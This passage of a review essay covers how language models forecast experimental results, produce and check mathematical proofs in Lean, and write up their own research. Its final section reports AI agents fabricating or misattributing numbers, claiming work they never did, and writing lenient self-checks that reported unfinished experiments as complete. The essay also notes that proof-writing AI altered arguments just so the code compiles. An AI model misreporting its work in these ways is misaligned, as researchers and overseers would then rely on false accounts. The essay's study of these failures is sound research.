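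Other studies suggest where such forecasts are weakest. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that forecasts correlated with results at 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. These figures come from a single large study of emotions and gender. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used language models to predict the results of 276 economics experiments. The predictions were correct for 78% of them, but were less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. All 276 came from well-known publications, which a model may have read. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of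 one factor depends on another.

Survey experiments suit a text predictor unusually well because their outcomes are people's answers to questions. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cautions in a comment on the *Nature* study that predicting people's responses is different from understanding people. Experiments on cells and chemical reactions are a harder test because, unlike people, cells and chemicals don't produce text.

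### Physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments from papers published after 31 March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and what the researchers measured, and asks for the outcome. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for specialists in the relevant subfields.

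These low scores still overstate how well the models predict results, because two-fifths of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each has one right option, a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% on average. Accuracy was generally lower on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, and lower still on questions that asked for a number.

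To prevent leakage, the researchers chose papers newer than the models' training data and turned off web search. Some leakage is still possible, because results can circulate before a paper is published. But leakage could only have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models also rated feasibility, but they were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no more useful for predicting their accuracy.

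The models also did better on the questions that the experts considered feasible. Some outcomes therefore follow from known principles, and the models could use those principles to some extent but couldn't tell when the principles applied. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, even when the models already knew most of those facts. Asking the models to write their own background usually lowered accuracy.

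This seems to contradict BrainBench, where accuracy rose with confidence for every model. Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the difference in perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The contrast fits the earlier finding that a model's probabilities can contain information missing from its answers, although the questions and models also differed. BrainBench also showed only that confidence and accuracy rise together. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time when 80% sure and 70% of the time when 95% sure would show the same pattern and still be badly overconfident.

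*SciPredict* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The most recent evidence comes from AI research, where experiments are quick enough to test forecasters on new ones.

### Forecasting AI experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with a program that retrieved relevant papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned on past outcomes matched or beat leading models at this kind of prediction, though only in language processing.

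*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict an experiment's numerical score. The study started with working solutions to eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. AI models proposed changes to these solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then carried them out. Given each change and its code, five models predicted the new score. After exclusions, 269 changes remained.

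The table gives each model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in its predictions that the actual outcomes explain. The slope is how much a model's prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is one unit larger. The last column, calculated from $R^2$ and the slope, shows how much the actual change rises when the prediction is one unit larger.

| Model | Right direction | $R^2$ | Slope | Actual change per unit predicted |
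|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. This is true of changes that turned out to be large, but it doesn't mean the models are too cautious. A very large result usually depends partly on details that no forecaster could foresee, so even an ideal forecast of it tends to be too small. A forecaster with an $R^2$ of 0.49 that always gave the correct expected value would have a slope of 0.49, and Claude Opus 5.5's slope is steeper.

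Someone who uses the forecasts needs the last column, which gives the slope of the actual change against the predicted change. For straight lines fitted by least squares, the two slopes multiply to $R^2$, so this slope is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, for Opus 5.5. When the model predicts a change one unit larger, the actual change is only 0.8 units larger on average. By this measure, all five models exaggerate, as GPT-4 did in social science.

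The researchers ran the experiments themselves, so no model could have read the results. The models may have read about the competitions, though, including which methods worked on the same data. Accuracy also varied between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra having an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. The test mixed good ideas with deliberately bad ones, which probably made it easier than ranking only ideas that a researcher hopes will work.

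More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49, but knowledge from earlier experiments may improve predictions more than extra reasoning or a different model would. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew such knowledge from over 2,600 records across nine research settings and found that it raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. The models apparently lacked facts specific to each setting.

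### Models trained only on old text

Another way to prevent leakage is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed asking whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 wouldn't be enough, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

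Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured how well it predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder to predict, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the difficulty levelled off. This is only a rough measure of foresight, because new names and words can also make a description hard to predict.

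Modern text can get past even this safeguard, because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and notes that even a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern account of it.

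Attempts to make scientific discoveries with language models have mostly failed so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on several of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers sounded like plausible physics but led to no useful result. Hla had also chosen the clues with hindsight, so a success would have shown less than an unaided discovery.

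Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that failure is to be expected. Einstein had few observations to generalise from, and nobody could deduce his starting assumptions, because they were premises. Zahavy concludes that language models lack the ability to form such new explanations. The scarcity of data is a problem for the view that compression leads to discovery, since a theory that explains a few odd measurements saves very few bits. But the experiments used small models, so they can't settle whether the limit is fundamental. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to run Hassabis's test on a model as strong as today's.

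### Choosing experiments or replacing them

A model can be accurate enough to help choose experiments long before it is accurate enough to replace them. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work, and a model judges 80% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. It will recommend 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones. A laboratory that tests only those 26 will find 8 of the 10 good ideas with about a quarter of the tests, but one that accepts the recommendations without testing will be wrong about 18 of them.

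The accuracy needed to skip an experiment depends on what a mistake costs. If the experiment costs $C$ and would settle the question, and acting on a wrong forecast costs $D$, then skipping it makes sense when the forecast's chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$(1-p)\,D < C$$

$p$ must exceed 80% for a $1,000 training run where a mistake would waste $5,000, and 99.9% for a $10 million drug trial where a mistake would cost $10 billion. The formula requires the probability for the specific forecast, so an average accuracy of 82% isn't enough. A model would need a long record of calibrated forecasts on the same kind of experiment, but the *SciPredict* models could not distinguish their better forecasts from their worse ones.

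Current models are already useful for ranking ideas. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves, on average, about 70% of the best available idea's improvement over the average idea.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people, but study ways to combine model predictions with human answers. In one method, a model predicts the answers of a very large group, and researchers use a smaller group of real people to measure how far off the predictions are on average. If the predictions explained half of the variation between people, a well-tuned version of this method would need about half as many participants for the same precision. If they explained none, the researchers would still get a valid answer,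 but would need as many participants as they would without the model.

Using a model's forecasts to choose experiments risks excluding those that could overturn what the model has learned, because it is likely to rate them as hopeless. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may abandon studies when their predictions contradict a model's, even if the model has learned an error from the literature. A model trained on the medical papers of 1975, for example, would probably have given a low ranking to a trial of antibiotics for stomach ulcers, a treatment that later proved effective.

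## New mathematics

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so nobody has to run an experiment. But checking takes time and expertise, and even experts overlook mistakes in long proofs.

### Seven hundred open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, the 700 problems that the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures along with the successes. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in AI verifier judged them. The verifier passed 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

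| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but answers a question Erdős didn't mean to ask | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Only four of the 13 seemed new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. The team judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. For five of the others, Aletheia had found a solution that someone had already published. For the rest, the mathematicians later found an earlier solution themselves. One of those problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered another. The team had at one point counted nine new results, before experts searched the literature more thoroughly.

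The AI verifier was weak, accepting at least 22% of Aletheia's wrong proofs. Leaving out the 12 solutions that the mathematicians couldn't classify, Aletheia made at most 625 wrong attempts, and the verifier passed 137 of them. A perfect proof checker would have rejected all 137, but 50 of the remaining 63 proofs would still have answered the wrong question, so the share of useful answers would have risen from 6.5% to only 21%.

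To do better than that, someone has to state the problems correctly, which was surprisingly hard. Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, but some problems contained copying errors or omissions. In one case, the website had accurately copied a problem that Erdős had misstated in a paper.

The human graders also disagreed at times. Five of them assessed one solution that relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted it, but the fifth thought it was too vague, and they still disagreed after debating it.

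Google DeepMind later used a proof checker on the same kind of problem. *Who verifies the verifier?*, which the company published in May 2026, describes the system. A language model writes a proof in Lean, and if Lean rejects it, the model gets the error messages and tries again. The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. It failed about as often as Aletheia, but no mathematician had to read the failed proofs.

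### First Proof

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of mathematicians tested newer systems on unpublished research in a benchmark called First Proof. Contributors supplied ten problems that had come up in their own work, each with a solution of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in print. They first tried the problems on several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten.

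The organisers then ran four stronger systems themselves, without human help and with a 24-hour limit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were academic teams' programs that made many calls to public models. The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. About 30 expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote each one, and at least two referees read each solution.

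At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems, meaning it needed at most minor revisions. Two more problems had a solution that might work after major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. One system impressed the referees by solving a problem about equations with random noise in a different way from the human solution.

Four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. Someone who used only one of them might solve fewer, and would need a referee to know which solutions were correct. The problems were also unusual. The organisers made the set harder by excluding anything that weaker models could solve, but easier by choosing only problems with a short proof that a human had already found.

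The referees noticed that many solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. This is awkward for readers because the detail makes the proof look careful even though the difficult steps get little attention. Some solutions justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A system that had learned how proofs read might well write this way. Published papers often appeal to "standard arguments" too, but their authors can usually supply the argument if asked.

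Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar question. Several solutions to that problem reused the earlier paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". First Proof scheduled a third batch, with a similar procedure, for August to October 2026.

### Saying the right thing in Lean

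A proof in Lean is computer code. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so a proof can't skip steps by appealing to "standard arguments". Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Thomas Hales led the formalisation of his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The formalisation took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

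OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, responded on his blog, Xena, with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He listed four questions that people should ask before they trust such code:

1. Does the formal statement say what the theorem says in ordinary language?
2. Does all the code compile?
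3. Does the code prove exactly that statement, without altered definitions or added axioms?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question is the hardest to answer automatically. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is stated for the natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. This version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

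That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Many of Aletheia's 50 answers to misread problems involved this kind of mistake. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

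This argument only rules out definitions that wrongly leave a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would fail. If a faulty definition made the list too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would report no error.

Sometimes the code doesn't state the advertised theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. One paper, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Of the papers without Lean code, OpenAI has so far retracted three because of a sign error.

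Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not support the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any Lean proof of a theorem from faithfully translating a particular written argument. An AI that aims only to make the code compile can change the argument. They show that this happened with OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, so the Lean code doesn't match the prose. In such cases Lean has checked the theorem but not the written argument, and a student who reads the prose to learn the method could learn an argument that doesn't work.

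They also prove that no general procedure can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than any standard uncomputable problem. These proofs cover the worst possible texts, so they give little idea of how often translations go wrong in practice, and the examples are more useful for judging that.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number $s$ greater than 1, this is the sum

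$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half, which puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an accompanying paper. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

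The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after the volunteers had gone through each of Buzzard's four questions. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the statement.

The statement was the easiest part to check because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the one in Mathlib. The zeta function is also much simpler to define than the sporadic groups, so nobody had to rely on definitions written by an AI.

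Compiling the code took a lot of computing power. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 500 gigabytes. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that everything compiled and gave the same result. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) independently checked the proof at the University of Waterloo and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

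The third question matters because code can change the meaning of a statement without altering its wording, for example by redefining the zeta function. The volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code. Two programs then confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the copy of Mathlib in use was byte-for-byte identical to the official one and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

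To answer the last question, the volunteers exported the finished proof as plain data, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. They ran it through Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. All of them accepted it, and the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

A proof written by a human fared worse that day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that appeared to prove the same hypothesis without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

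The Riemann hypothesis was one of several major results that autumn. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists a proof that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can break down without any outside force. The proof was written with heavy AI assistance and has both a readable paper and Lean code.

### Bugs in the checker

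All this trust depends on the checkers, and they have failed before. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker written separately in another language, both accepted the disproof.

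de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed about a week before anyone reported Lean's. The disproof exploited both bugs and passed an outdated version of nanoda.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks independent checkers have a poor record. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is somewhat reassured by the same episode, because it took two separate bugs to fool both programs. He may be right, but the checkers are less independent than their number suggests. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug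 as Lean because it copied part of Lean's design.

A stronger safeguard is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in October Lean added a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision.

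Claude helped to find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This is less worrying than it may seem, because Lean's official kernel had verified the proof about con-leche, and other checkers, written by people, also accepted the Riemann proof. For the theorem to be wrong, all of these would need flaws that let the error through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring for now, although training a model against a checker rewards it for finding the checker's bugs.

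### What the proofs imply about a model's grasp

Frequent checks make it possible for an unreliable model to write a very long proof. The Riemann code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake and nobody checked them, LeCun's formula would give the whole proof a chance of

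$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{819{,}000} \approx 44\%$$

of being sound. With a check after every lemma, mistakes don't accumulate. A model that needed ten attempts at each lemma on average would make about 8.2 million attempts in total, and the finished proof would contain no mistakes that the checker could detect.

Lean also shows the model what it has proved and what remains, so the model doesn't have to track the state of the proof internally. The taxi and Othello networks went wrong in their internal tracking. Success in Lean is therefore weak evidence that a model can track a hidden state by itself.

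The Fermat project is better evidence of an ability to formalise a known proof than of an ability to find new mathematics. Lean can reject a false lemma, but it can't show whether a true one is useful. Claude agents proved 30,300 intermediate results in the project and used 29,500 of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That 97% is impressive, but the agents had a plan to follow, which Buzzard identifies in *FLT* (2026) as a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The Next Web reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formalisation, which seems fair for a translation of a known argument.

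The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof to translate. Maier summarises Alpöge's own account of how they found one. Stepanov's older method proves a similar statement about curves by using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, a technique that carries functions from one group of symmetries to another. If this account is right, Claude used existing techniques in a way that no text in its training data described. That would be hard to explain as imitation of familiar proofs, and it would support the view that these models learn more about mathematics than how mathematicians write.

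The case has some weaknesses as evidence. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he guided the model through months of repeated attempts, so his account doesn't cleanly separate the model's contribution from his own. Torres cites a *Quanta* article that contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. Neither case isolates the effect of next-token prediction, because both companies' models had also been through post-training.

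The length of the proof doesn't show whether Claude had only a vague idea of where it was going. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 76,000. All six kernels that Rubinstein's team ran accepted the short version. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, but the extra length could have come from Claude or from Alpöge's choices. The length of the prose version, which Alpöge didn't publish, is no better guide. He had said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was about 60,000.

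Mathematicians disagree about how much such successes show. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems", in prose as well as in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the fluid equations, called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", comparing it to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. De Toffoli and Duede quote him in *After Math* (2026) and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess.

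Feng and colleagues concluded that the Erdős problems their agent settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The First Proof organisers found that AI systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Both findings concern weaker systems from June 2026 or earlier, and the Riemann proof shows that AI can now do more than this with expert guidance. The findings may still describe what happens when someone gives a model a random open problem.

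### Definitions and explanations

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI systems on it. Avigad and colleagues support large-scale formalisation if people do it well, but fear that having AI formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible would probably do "lasting damage". A poor definition can compile just as well as a good one, and later proofs may then depend on it.

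A checker also can't explain why a theorem is true. In a September Mastodon post, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. An answer would have little direct effect on weather forecasts, because engineers and meteorologists already know how well their simulations work. The problem's main value to mathematicians was the new ideas it might inspire, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. For similar reasons, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give people credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, comparable to the credit they have traditionally given for new proofs.

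Others reply that the explanations will follow. Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler and plans to write it up properly. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects the proof to stand but thinks it will take years to extract its ideas. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them.

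## Research reports written by AI agents

An agent that runs an experiment and writes it up can reopen the files containing its code, settings and results, so it doesn't have to infer what it did. A language model may get a stranger's birthday wrong because the date never appeared in its training text, or wrongly forecast an experiment's result because nobody has run the experiment. But if an agent reports a wrong figure for its own experiment, the right one is usually in its files. To report accurately, it has to find the right entry and describe it correctly, which can be hard after several hours and thousands of steps.

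### A paper that passed peer review

The best-known success is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It uses language models to propose ideas, search the literature, write and run code, and write the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew an AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

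The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three ordinary papers would get about two acceptances on average. The researchers had also picked these three from a larger set and discarded weaker output at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. They judged none of the three good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Acceptance is also a noisy signal of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

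The workshop's reviewers judged only a manuscript, so their scores don't show whether its numbers matched the logs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found invented numerical results in papers the system wrote.

### Comparing papers with their logs

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 201 topics from machine-learning workshops, found that AI agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Most newer agents also frequently misreport their work, but the best do so much less often.

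The evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, for which Welleck and colleagues collected 15 open problems from ten scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to one of the scientist's own papers and came with a list of conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted every problem. They had the original paper with its code and data, plenty of computing power, internet access and no time limit. Their instructions listed every condition, including the requirement that each number be traceable to a log.

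GPT-6 Astra then judged each paper four times against the agent's files. Of the 135 papers, 114 broke at least one integrity condition. In 90, the description didn't match the code; in 85, the numbers contradicted the records; and in 68, the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. No paper met all the scientists' research conditions.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met |
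|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Each paper had to meet about 18 integrity conditions, and missing even one failed the whole paper. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each condition, only 15% of its papers would pass. If papers had to meet only 90% of the conditions, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers would pass, as would 9 each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents would still have no passing papers, so the strict rule alone doesn't explain their failures.

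A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers and came first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models'. But it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the exact number of failures.

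Many of the faults are small misdescriptions. One agent reported 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment after running nine. Agents often missed such faults because they checked their own work too leniently. Welleck and colleagues found this leniency in 58 of the 64 runs they examined by hand. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the script instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

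### From the log to the printed number

Some errors come from attributing a correct result to the wrong method. In one quantum-computing example from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, an agent ran a baseline without the constraint that its own method had to satisfy. The run saved `final_fid = 0.99920`, the fidelity, which measures how closely a simulated quantum state matches the correct one, with 1 a perfect match. In its paper, the agent reported 0.9992 as the fidelity of its own method.

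The rounding is correct, and 0.9992 does appear in the agent's files. But that number comes from the baseline run, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the new method satisfies the constraint with almost no loss of accuracy.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers by hand, from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers, and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 matched the right entry in the agent's files, 47 appeared in the files only as a different quantity, and 6 didn't appear at all. The researchers had deliberately included extra numbers that a program had already traced, so these counts make the papers look better than they are. With a correction for this, between about 23% and 31% of the reported results lacked the right source.

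The researchers conclude that agents misattribute real numbers much more often than they invent them. The split of 47 misattributed to 6 invented is weaker support for this than it seems, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something and be counted as misattributed. When the researchers changed reported values slightly, to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. The kinds of matches are better evidence. Most look like copying mistakes, such as a baseline's result given for the new method or a standard deviation given as a mean, and only a few are coincidences, such as a match with a timer.

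The sample also excluded whole numbers, so it couldn't include a false claim of ten repetitions. It is therefore weak evidence of how often agents claim work they never did. The official judge found such claims in half of the papers.

Because a plain search can't catch a misplaced number, the researchers wrote a program that also compares the surrounding words. If $C$ is the set of words around a number in the paper and $E$ the set attached to a matching entry in the files, the score is

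$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

To earn a certificate, a number must meet a cut-off score of 0.12 and score higher than up to ten slightly altered versions of itself. In one paper, a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matched an entry named `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a score of 0.38. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best-scoring one was a configuration setting, with a score of 0.11.

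Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 had the right source. However, it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are also sound, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of an error. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Part of this gap probably reflects how clearly each agent labels its results. The program finds only about a third of sound numbers overall, so it must find GPT-6 Astra's more easily than most.

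### Recomputing every number

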